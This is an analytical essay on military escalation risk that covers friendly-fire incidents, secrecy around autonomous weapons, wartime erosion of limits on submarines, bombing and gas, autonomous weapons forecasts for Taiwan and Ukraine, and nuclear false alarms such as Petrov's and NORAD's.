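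The Patriot crews did not know how their own army's equipment could fail, and a rival's sailors will know less about an unfamiliar boat. The comparison is limited because the crews thought a missile was about to hit them, while sailors watching a boat circle a few miles away usually have more time to ask questions.

### Friendly fire since 2024

Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the findings of the Navy inquiry, released a year after the incident. The data link between the ships and jets had failed for about three hours that evening, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been unreliable for weeks. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they mistook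 the returning jets for missiles. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the IFF were working. After the first report of the engagement, almost five minutes passed without an order to hold fire.

The crew had reason to expect missiles, since Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times. But Gettysburg had been in the area for only a few days and had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time under way apart from the carrier, so its crew was in a sense unfamiliar with its own side's aircraft. The U.S. Navy concluded that too little joint training had contributed to the shootdown.

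The losses of 2026 are harder to interpret. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data showing that the United States lost three F-15Es to friendly fire over Kuwait during the war with Iran. Early accounts disagreed about the cause. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* considered a Kuwaiti Patriot more likely but noted that anonymous sources had blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a pilot fired, the case is weak evidence about automated air defence. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which doesn't show whether software contributed.

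### Why states keep the answers secret

Navies could reduce these risks by telling each other how their machines behave. Leys explains that they hesitate because a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon. If a rival knows that a boat always turns away when a ship comes within 200 metres, it can drive the boat out of a channel without firing. If it knows that a boat shoots only when its radar and camera agree, it can prevent the boat from shooting by blinding the camera.

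Secrecy makes more military sense for an autonomous boat's sensors and tactics than for its warning distance. A warning to stay 500 metres away works only if other ships know about it, and publishing the distance doesn't reveal how the boat detects or classifies them. Keeping sensors and tactics secret helps mostly if there is a war, but it adds to the risk that the other side will misread the boat in the crisis before one.

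Leys warns that if the United States used autonomous weapons in a humanitarian intervention, stronger rivals could learn what the weapons can do. A military therefore has reason to save its best tactics for a major war. Rivals who watch its autonomous boats on peacetime patrols may then learn a great deal about behaviour that the boats would abandon once fighting began.

A navy that cannot get answers may send a vessel or drone close to the rival's boats to see how they react. Leys imagines such an encounter in the air. A Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 and its four autonomous escorts. One escort's software calculates that the F-35 is in danger. The escort is too close to shoot safely, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more patrols. Leys thinks the governments would probably be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died, but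 the extra patrols would create more chances for another collision.

Probing is dangerous because the side doing it doesn't yet know how close it can get without drawing fire, which is often what it wants to find out. If each approach had a 1 per cent chance of drawing fire, fifty approaches would have about a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one shooting. The fleet being probed also has to decide whether each approach is a test or a real attack, and it would be easier to surprise if it treated them all as tests.

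### Whether experience solves the problem

Unfamiliarity should fade with repeated encounters. Crews who meet the same boats every week will learn how they turn, how close they come and which movements mean nothing. The captain of USS Sides relied partly on precedent when he correctly judged the airliner. The Gettysburg findings also suggest that more time working together would have helped.

The earlier example suggests how much experience a crew would need. Suppose it watches ten harmless encounters and never sees the boats form a line. If the true rate were 30 per cent, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so the crew can largely rule that rate out. It would happen 35 per cent of the time at a rate of 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent. After ten encounters, the crew therefore cannot tell whether the rate is 10 per cent, in which case a line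 means a 32 per cent chance of attack, or 1 per cent, in which case it means an 83 per cent chance. Fifty harmless encounters without a line would distinguish the two rates fairly well, provided that the boats' behaviour stayed the same throughout.

Leys doubts that experience with a rival's autonomous systems would prevent misreading. Militaries want to field their newest systems, so lessons from an encounter between two older ones may not apply to their successors. A software update can also change how a boat behaves without changing how it looks, so a rival that has observed it fifty times may keep trusting those observations after the program has been replaced. Experience is a better guide to physical limits, such as a hull's top speed or a missile's range, than to intentions.

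People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. The captain of the Vincennes had seen airliners keep to the exact centre of their routes, so Flight 655 looked suspicious to him when it flew three or four miles off centre, although the route was 20 miles wide. Patriot crews learned from 1991 that they could trust their system. In both cases people drew too much from real experience, and they had better access to the facts than a rival would. A destroyer's crew that sees a boat make a strange turn may never find out whether the cause was an order, a fault or a tactic, so it can't correct a bad guess.

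Combat provides more observations, but mostly to the countries doing the fighting. Russian troops have learned a lot about Ukrainian drones since 2022, but a Chinese captain can learn little from that about how an American autonomous boat will react to his ship. He would learn more from watching the boats patrol the strait in peacetime, as long as their instructions stayed the same when a crisis began. If an admiral shortened the distance at which they hold fire, or let them keep fighting after losing contact, the captain would be judging them by how they had behaved under the old orders.

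## Have limits on weapons agreed in peacetime survived war?

At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the US chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order let American submarines attack merchant ships without warning, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a 2009 book about the decision. A treaty that still bound the United States forbade such attacks.

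Besides the submarine rule, governments tried between the world wars to limit the bombing of cities and the use of poison gas. The limits on submarines and bombing broke down in the Second World War, but Britain and Germany never used their gas stocks against each other. Legro (1994) compares the three cases in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. He argues that differences in what was at stake can't explain why only the limit on gas held, since all three cases come from the same war.

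### Submarines

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 made submarines follow the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before moving its passengers and crew to a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A protocol of November 1936 repeated the rule word for word. According to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), the rule has no time limit and the protocol has 53 parties. Britain and Germany accepted it, and the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* shows states including Afghanistan and El Salvador joining in 1937.

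The rule was awkward for submarines, which had to surface to search a ship and had few sailors to spare for a boarding party. A single gun on a merchant ship could threaten them. In 1935 the American naval officer Hyman Rickover pointed out that the treaty protected armed and unarmed merchant ships equally. He predicted that navies would ignore it.

Germany still began the war with strict orders to comply, because Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. Its captain said he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser. Legro doubts that confusion explains much, since the evening was clear and U-30 came close enough for its crew to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. He attributes the attack more to training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats,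 had taught his crews to attack merchant shipping and not to miss opportunities. They had practised restraint so little that they needed instructions on the rule just before the war.

Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which arguably broke the spirit of the protocol. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for more freedom to attack. Later that September, a German naval staff memo suggested silently approving attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, and having captains write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order. By October, Germany had largely stopped following the rule when attacking British shipping.

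Britain, by contrast, kept its submarines under the restrictions until the spring of 1940. The Royal Navy regarded attacks on trade as a weaker power's method and trained its submarines to attack warships. The first vessel they sank by accident in the war was another British submarine. In December 1939 HMS Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen and surfaced to order her to stop, as the rule required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed Bremen, because she was serving as a troopship.

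The American reversal followed a year of quiet preparation, according to HistoryNet. A war plan of December 1940 let fleet commanders bar merchant ships from designated areas. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping there. By September, Stark and his chief planner had decided to begin unrestricted warfare as soon as war broke out, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would justify it as retaliation.

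Accounts differ on how well the chain of command worked. Holland's *Execute Against Japan*, another review of the 2009 book, repeats the book's finding that Hart gave his own order before Stark's arrived. HistoryNet's reviewer checked the message form and the fleet's war diary and concluded that Hart waited for Stark's order. No document shows that Stark discussed the decision with President Roosevelt, though the reviewer hesitates to rule it out because Roosevelt followed naval affairs closely. Naval staff may therefore have abandoned a US treaty obligation without consulting the president.

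### Cities

No treaty protected cities from bombing, but at the start of the war Britain and Germany agreed to avoid bombing civilians and undefended cities. By Legro's account, the agreement kept its legitimacy for about nine months. That was longer than Germany complied with the submarine treaty, even though the bombing agreement was loosely worded. Historians still argue over whether Warsaw and Rotterdam, which Germany bombed in that period, counted as defended.

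On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked the German city of Mönchengladbach, possibly without cabinet approval. Four days later the British government authorised a bombing offensive. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, but it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought that someone had panicked under the pressure of the battle for France, or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own.

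Britain reacted very differently to the stray German raid on London that August. Twelve bombers had overshot factories and refineries to the east and killed four people, and Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin in reply. Legro thinks Churchill may have known that the raid was a mistake. The raid was too small to look like the start of a campaign. Churchill had also already asked in July for the ability to bomb Berlin from 1 September.

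Legro attributes the contrast to each air force's beliefs about war. The RAF had built itself around strategic bombing, and its former chief Hugh Trenchard claimed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. RAF commanders had lobbied for attacks on Germany since the invasion of France. The Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to support ground forces.

Strategic advantage explains some of this too. After France fell, Britain had few other ways of hitting Germany, while Hitler still hoped for a peace with Britain that would free his forces to turn east. Legro points out, however, that German restraint continued after July, when it was clear that Britain would fight on. He also finds little direct evidence for the theory that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German attacks away from British airfields, and notes that the fighter force was not yet in the serious trouble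 it faced two weeks later. The RAF's beliefs and Britain's military needs both favoured bombing, so this case can't show which mattered more.

### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of chemical weapons, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect it when war began. General Hermann Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, believed that when both sides were equally prepared, the attacker had the advantage because he could choose the time and place. Schelling expected this kind of first-strike advantage to produce fear of surprise attack, so restraint should have been hard to maintain with gas.

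There were also plenty of accidents and provocations:

- In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas, which killed or injured several Germans. German commanders assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In 1941 the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds. It conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and otherwise ignored the matter.
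- In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. Some 1,000 civilians died in the raid and its aftermath, many of them from the gas. The Allies tried to cover up the accident.
- At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied chemical store, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. This story comes from a British wartime official.

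Legro again credits military culture for the restraint. British officers disliked gas as a technical weapon that brought civilian chemists into their work, and the RAF did not want it to replace high explosives in its bombers. German generals planned fast armoured advances, which gas would have slowed. Both militaries therefore had reasons to treat each incident as an accident.

Fear of retaliation also fits the evidence, including much of Legro's own. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore Japan's use of gas in China, partly because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India. Japan was using gas against an enemy that could do little to retaliate in kind. Legro answers that British chiefs still refused to accept evidence of Japanese gas attacks in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. But Germany could still have used gas against Britain, so fear of retaliation could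 still explain their refusal.

### What separates the cases

Legro tests his theory on seven episodes from these cases against three other accounts of unintended escalation. One attributes escalation to chance and confusion in battle, and another to the fear and insecurity of rivals. The third assumes that all militaries push for escalation once they have prepared for a type of warfare. Legro's theory, based on military culture, predicts all seven outcomes, while none of the others predicts more than three. The result is impressive, but Legro chose the episodes and decided what each theory would predict, and all seven come from two countries in one war.

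The American submarine decision, which is not among the seven, is harder for Legro to explain. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009), the book behind both reviews, says that American submariners had to reinvent their tactics in combat and that the navy removed some commanders for lack of aggressiveness. Their training had not prepared them for the campaign Stark ordered. But as early as 1919, a panel of submarine officers had argued that cutting Japan's sea links was the quickest way to defeat it. That belief was a fairly good judgement about strategic advantage, though a defender of Legro could also call it part of the navy's culture.

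Legal strength is the weakest explanation. In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) discusses scholars' hopes that international norms could help control the use of heinous weapons. The gas ban fits those hopes, and the failure of the loosely worded bombing agreement partly fits them too. But Germany dropped the submarine rule within weeks, even though it was detailed, binding and permanent. Holland notes that the rule is still technically the law.

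The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to have mattered. The entries are rough judgements.

| Limit | Value of breaking it | Was a breach clear? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Had forces trained for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines, 1939 | Small at first, with 26 ocean-going boats, but large in a long war | Often disputable | Barely, once Britain had cleared much German shipping from the seas | Yes |
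| American submarines, 1941 | Very large | Yes | Partly, but Japan depended heavily on shipping | Poorly |
| British bombing, 1940 | Large, in the RAF's view | Often disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Gas in Europe | Doubtful for fast-moving armies | Usually | Yes | Partly, but commanders disliked it |

The military value of breaking a limit seems to matter most to whether it survives. Commanders expected both submarine campaigns and the bombing offensive to achieve something they badly wanted, but they expected less from gas. The threat of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of cities, though it probably helped to prevent gas attacks, which commanders were already reluctant to make. Training in a forbidden method made violations more likely and escalation easier, but it was not essential, since the US Navy abandoned the limits on submarine warfare before it learned the forbidden method.

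On these conditions, a general limit on autonomous weapons looks more like the submarine rule than the gas ban. Suppose two navies promise that a person will approve every shot from an uncrewed boat. Each would gain from breaking the promise as soon as the enemy jammed its radio, and a breach would be hard to detect. The German memo of 1939 relied on captains to falsify their diaries. A navy that broke this promise could similarly claim that an operator had approved the shot, and its rival could not check.

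Retaliation is a weak safeguard for the same reason. Each side could credibly threaten to reply in kind, because it could quickly give its own boats the same freedom. But that threat can't deter a violation that the other side won't notice, and a side that only suspects a violation may retaliate for something that never happened.

Under Legro's theory, a navy's response to an apparent violation may depend on how its officers view the weapon. Officers who distrust autonomous weapons might accept that a rival's autonomous boat fired by mistake, as German commanders did when Polish forces used gas. A navy that has built its plans around swarms has more reason to treat the shot as proof that the limit no longer holds.

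### Two forecasts for Taiwan

CNAS forecasts that limits on lethal autonomy would be "swept aside" in large-scale combat between the United States and China. Besides jamming, it gives reasons why such limits would be weak at sea and in the air. Most targets there are ships and aircraft rather than people, so CNAS expects less resistance to autonomous attacks. Navies have also used partly autonomous defences for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, and the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile may already count as autonomous weapons under some definitions.

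The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the US president would be unlikely to authorise fully autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan in which coastguard vessels board merchant ships and Beijing tries to avoid open fighting. Its reasons are that the weapons would add little to surveillance or to escorting merchant ships, that programming them to be neither too aggressive nor too passive would be difficult, and that leaders would want to judge for themselves whether China had crossed a red line.

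The weapons also would not work well as a threat, because Washington could not easily prove that it had ordered its boats to fire automatically on Chinese ships entering Taiwanese waters. The Belfer Center expects that Beijing might test the commitment step by step if it thought Washington was bluffing.

The two forecasts are compatible, since one is about a major war and the other about a confrontation short of war. The Belfer Center calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending Taiwan when communications fail, so it is forecasting that leaders will show restraint while the weapons offer them little. That restraint could still matter a great deal, because a mistaken shot during a blockade might start the larger war. But the forecast gives little evidence of whether the restraint would survive once that war began.

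The restraint also may not cover advanced smart mines, which American leaders might still lay during a blockade, according to the Belfer Center. Hammerhead, one such mine under development, could identify a hostile ship by its signature and launch a homing torpedo at it. A mine that does this without an operator's approval is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, even if leaders don't think of it as one.

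A blockade could quickly become an invasion. Chinese warships would already be around Taiwan, so the United States would probably have less time to notice the change. The Belfer Center recommends that commanders write detailed plans for autonomous weapons and practise them beforehand. This is sensible military advice and might prevent some mistakes, but it would make the restraint easier to drop, much as a year of planning allowed Stark to issue his order within hours.

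### What Ukraine shows

Russia and Ukraine never agreed to limit autonomous weapons, so their war can't show whether such a limit would hold. It does show how jamming affects human control. The Belfer Center reports that jamming, false GPS signals and other defences made drones in Ukraine less effective from late summer 2024.

Armies have responded to jamming in two ways, with opposite effects on human control. Some Ukrainian units went back to steering drones through a wire, which enemy jammers can't block, so the operator can still change course or call off the attack. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones had autonomous final guidance instead. An operator flies the drone to the target area and then switches on software that completes the attack even if the radio link fails.

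In both kinds of attack, a person still chooses the target or directs the drone towards it. But with autonomous final guidance, the operator may lose the chance to stop the attack. The Belfer Center cites the Switchblade, an American drone that dives into its target and explodes. Its operators program the target in advance and can call the drone off only while communications work. If the link fails and a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, they cannot stop the attack they approved earlier.

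Manufacturers' descriptions can make the fielded weapons sound more independent than they are. The marketing chief of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said the drone could lock on to a target and "basically maintain position on that target autonomously". That describes following a target, not choosing one. The Belfer Center found that AI in Switchblades and similar drones in Ukraine had only helped to identify targets, navigate and resist jamming, and considered these drones semi-autonomous. Drone makers have experimented with weapons that choose their own targets, but that doesn't establish that soldiers routinely use such weapons in combat.

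Restraint may also explain only part of the remaining human control. The Belfer Center described the use of AI in uncrewed systems in the war as still at an early stage, so armies may have kept people choosing targets partly because the software could not yet do it reliably. If so, they may let the software choose targets once it improves, without deciding to abandon a limit.

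## What kept nuclear crises and false alarms from becoming war?

Nuclear crises are harder to learn from than the limits on submarine warfare and city bombing. Those limits clearly failed when navies and air forces carried out the attacks they ruled out. No nuclear crisis has ended in nuclear war, and several explanations fit that result.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best documented of these cases. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of weapons shipments and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, American and Soviet forces had three encounters that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had planned.

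### The reprisal that Kennedy put off

The United States was photographing the missile sites with U-2s, unarmed high-altitude spy planes. On 23 October, Kennedy and his main crisis advisers, the ExComm, decided how to respond if a U-2 was attacked. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), if there was clear evidence of hostile action, the advisers expected to recommend "immediate retaliation" against the surface-to-air missile (SAM) site that had most likely fired. Kennedy kept the decision for himself, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could make it only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear.

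Four days later a missile brought down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites Russian documents showing that the Kremlin had not ordered the shot. Malinovsky and Ivanov (1962), the Soviet defence minister and a senior general, told Khrushchev that the plane was shot down to keep its photographs out of American hands. The next day Malinovsky (1962) told the Soviet commander in Cuba that he had been "too hasty". Malinovsky separately ordered him to ground his fighters so that they would not collide with American reconnaissance planes.

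Kennedy's advisers knew none of this. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) transcribes their meetings with him from his secret tapes. When Kennedy asked how to explain the "change of orders" in Moscow, McNamara said he didn't know how to interpret it. Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat, argued that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own, but that when a Russian crew fires a missile it "is not any accident". His inference was reasonable, but Moscow had not ordered the shot.

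At first Kennedy leaned towards carrying out the plan. He suggested that they "just take the reprisal without making any announcement", and McNamara wanted to destroy the site at dawn. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether the air force could do it that night, and McNamara said it was too late. But Kennedy also saw that destroying one site would leave the next U-2 exposed to all the others.

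By the evening Kennedy had decided to put off a small reprisal, partly because he was considering a much larger one. He wanted to know whether Khrushchev would accept his latest offer, and whether anyone would fire on Sunday's flights. He saw no good in beginning "to sort of half do it", and if the shooting continued without a satisfactory answer from Moscow, he was ready to consider attacking all the SAM sites on Monday. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) also records that he favoured air attacks on the sites if the shooting went on. Blight may be right to infer from the tapes that Kennedy would have traded missiles before going to war, but Kennedy never had to make that choice.

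According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later, unless the Soviets disarmed the missiles immediately. McNamara thought an all-out air attack on Cuba would almost certainly lead to an invasion. He expected that the Soviet Union would then probably attack the American nuclear missiles in Turkey, and that NATO would have to respond, at the very least against Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea. He called that exchange "damned dangerous" and wanted to defuse the missiles in Turkey before any attack on Cuba.

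Meanwhile the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, used the possible reprisal as a warning when he met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports Kennedy as saying that the military wanted to "respond to fire with fire" and that the government would have to do so. Kennedy also told Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would probably be removed in due course. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his own. The effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the concession, but the threat was useful only because the United States had not yet carried it out.

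### A lost plane and a cornered submarine

That afternoon Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the ExComm that another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error, and that Soviet fighters had taken off to intercept it. Kennedy decided to say nothing about the flight unless Moscow did. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified records, uses his often-quoted complaint that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word" as the heading for one of the documents it posted.

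In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan showed that the danger was greater than the ExComm realised. The American fighters sent to escort the U-2 home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because the crisis alert had changed their weapons. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

In the third encounter, the US Navy was hunting Soviet submarines near the blockade line and wanted them to surface. To signal this, it dropped practice depth charges, which make a bang but do little damage. Because a submerged crew might mistake them for real ones, Washington sent Moscow a notice explaining the signals. The notice seems never to have reached the submarines; Soviet submariners later said nobody had told them about it.

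*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) points out that the U.S. Navy did not know that each of the four Soviet submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the submarines, conditions that left the crews in a poor state to make careful decisions.

On the night of 27 October one of the submarines, B-59, ran out of battery power and had to surface among its pursuers. Accounts differ on what happened next. In the best-known version, three officers had to agree before the boat could fire its nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was the only one to refuse.

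The testimony collected by the National Security Archive is less clear-cut. In his only public account, from 1997, Arkhipov said that American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. He said the glare and noise left the captain, Valentin Savitsky, unable to understand what was happening, and that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct, believing that war had begun. After a couple of minutes, he said, it became clear that the planes were firing past the boat. He did not mention any role of his own or say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo.

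Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, recalled in 2012 that Savitsky had panicked and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. In his account, a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. But Ketov wasn't aboard, and none of the B-59 men who told similar stories had witnessed the exchange on the tower. The brigade's own report, drafted that December, did not mention the incident.

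Savitsky was probably badly shaken and took a few minutes to realize that nobody was attacking him. It is much less certain whether the three men voted. If Ketov was right, a man stuck on a staircase contributed to the outcome, as did Arkhipov's good sense.

### Test data and a faulty chip

A false alarm is a warning of a hostile act that has not happened. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) described for the Senate the two kinds of sensor in the American missile warning system of the 1970s. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because they relied on different physical effects, one could check the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, and to command posts elsewhere. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes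 to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for a test appeared on NORAD's live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter the official explanation. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the display did not match the sensor data. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites detected no launches. Officers on an emergency conference call concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

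Accounts of the 1979 NORAD false alarm disagree, and some are less reassuring than others. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. A later posting by the National Security Archive says that NORAD had by then concluded that an "attack was underway". Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that nobody had raised the alert of any nuclear forces. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post certainly took off, though the president was not aboard.

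Brown assured Carter that this kind of incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Seven months later there were three more false alarms, from a different cause.

The worst false alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's display after six minutes. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screens and the sensors showed no attack. The duty officers suspected an error from the start, but the alert lasted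 more than half an hour.

The fault was in a chip that helped prepare NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the line, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending. Technicians installed a program to catch the error, but the program failed when the error returned on 6 June, and SAC started its engines again.

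One detail from 3 June bears directly on automated responses. The Pentagon duty officer called a formal threat conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference also triggered a standard precaution, preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

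According to Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. He believed the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better.

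### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to check his warning against. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when its computer reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. They would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out the launches, because missiles that far away would still have been below the horizon.

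Stanislav Petrov reported the missile warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. He also admitted that he had not been sure. The satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rising missiles.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But a mistake would have been especially dangerous that month, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September and relations with Washington were very poor. Petrov also assumed that a US attack would begin with many missiles. His reasoning would have been wrong if the United States had ever planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts.

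On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine-launched missile, which could have reached Russian targets in perhaps ten minutes. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. They and their commanders kept tracking the rocket, and within several minutes its path showed that it would land well away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts doubt that Russia came anywhere near deciding to launch, partly because relations with the West were fairly good and nobody expected an attack.

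The Norwegian notice failed in the same way as the 1962 notice about depth charges. In both cases one government told another in good time, but the information did not reach the people who needed it, several levels further down.

### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staffs practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about how Moscow interpreted it.

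The alarming view is that Soviet leaders feared the Able Archer 83 exercise was cover for a real first strike and prepared to strike before it came. History News Network reports this view in an interview with Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the subject. The Soviet military flew more intelligence missions and raised the readiness of some air units in East Germany and Poland. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

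Sceptics read the same movements as ordinary caution. A 1984 American intelligence estimate described the Soviet reaction as elaborate but concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Drawing on records from former Warsaw Pact countries, the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth, because Soviet intelligence understood that it was watching an exercise.

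The readiness measures can't show whether Soviet leaders were frightened, because a government that was merely careful would have taken them too. Settling the question would take records of what those leaders said to each other that week. It is better established that Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, learned that Soviet aircraft were on alert and advised against raising the American alert. The 1990 review called his decision fortunate but poorly informed. If Soviet leaders were frightened, an American alert might have seemed to confirm their fears.

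### Sound procedures, cautious leaders or luck

Hart and Goldwater credited procedures, arguing that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly" because people caught the machines' errors. Their figures partly support this. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. They held only four conferences at the next level up and none at the highest level, which would have included the president. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later judged that the changes made after the alarms should prevent the same kinds of errors.

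Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* compares two theories about dangerous technology. One, based on studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers, holds that training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make hazardous work very safe. The other, Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", holds that in a complicated system with little slack, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that the nuclear record fits Perrow's theory better.

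One of Sagan's examples comes from the day after the U-2 was lost. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch. They realised their mistake only when no explosion followed. In 1979, test data again appeared on a live warning display. Sagan thought officials learned too little from such episodes because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, expressed a similar worry that year about a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

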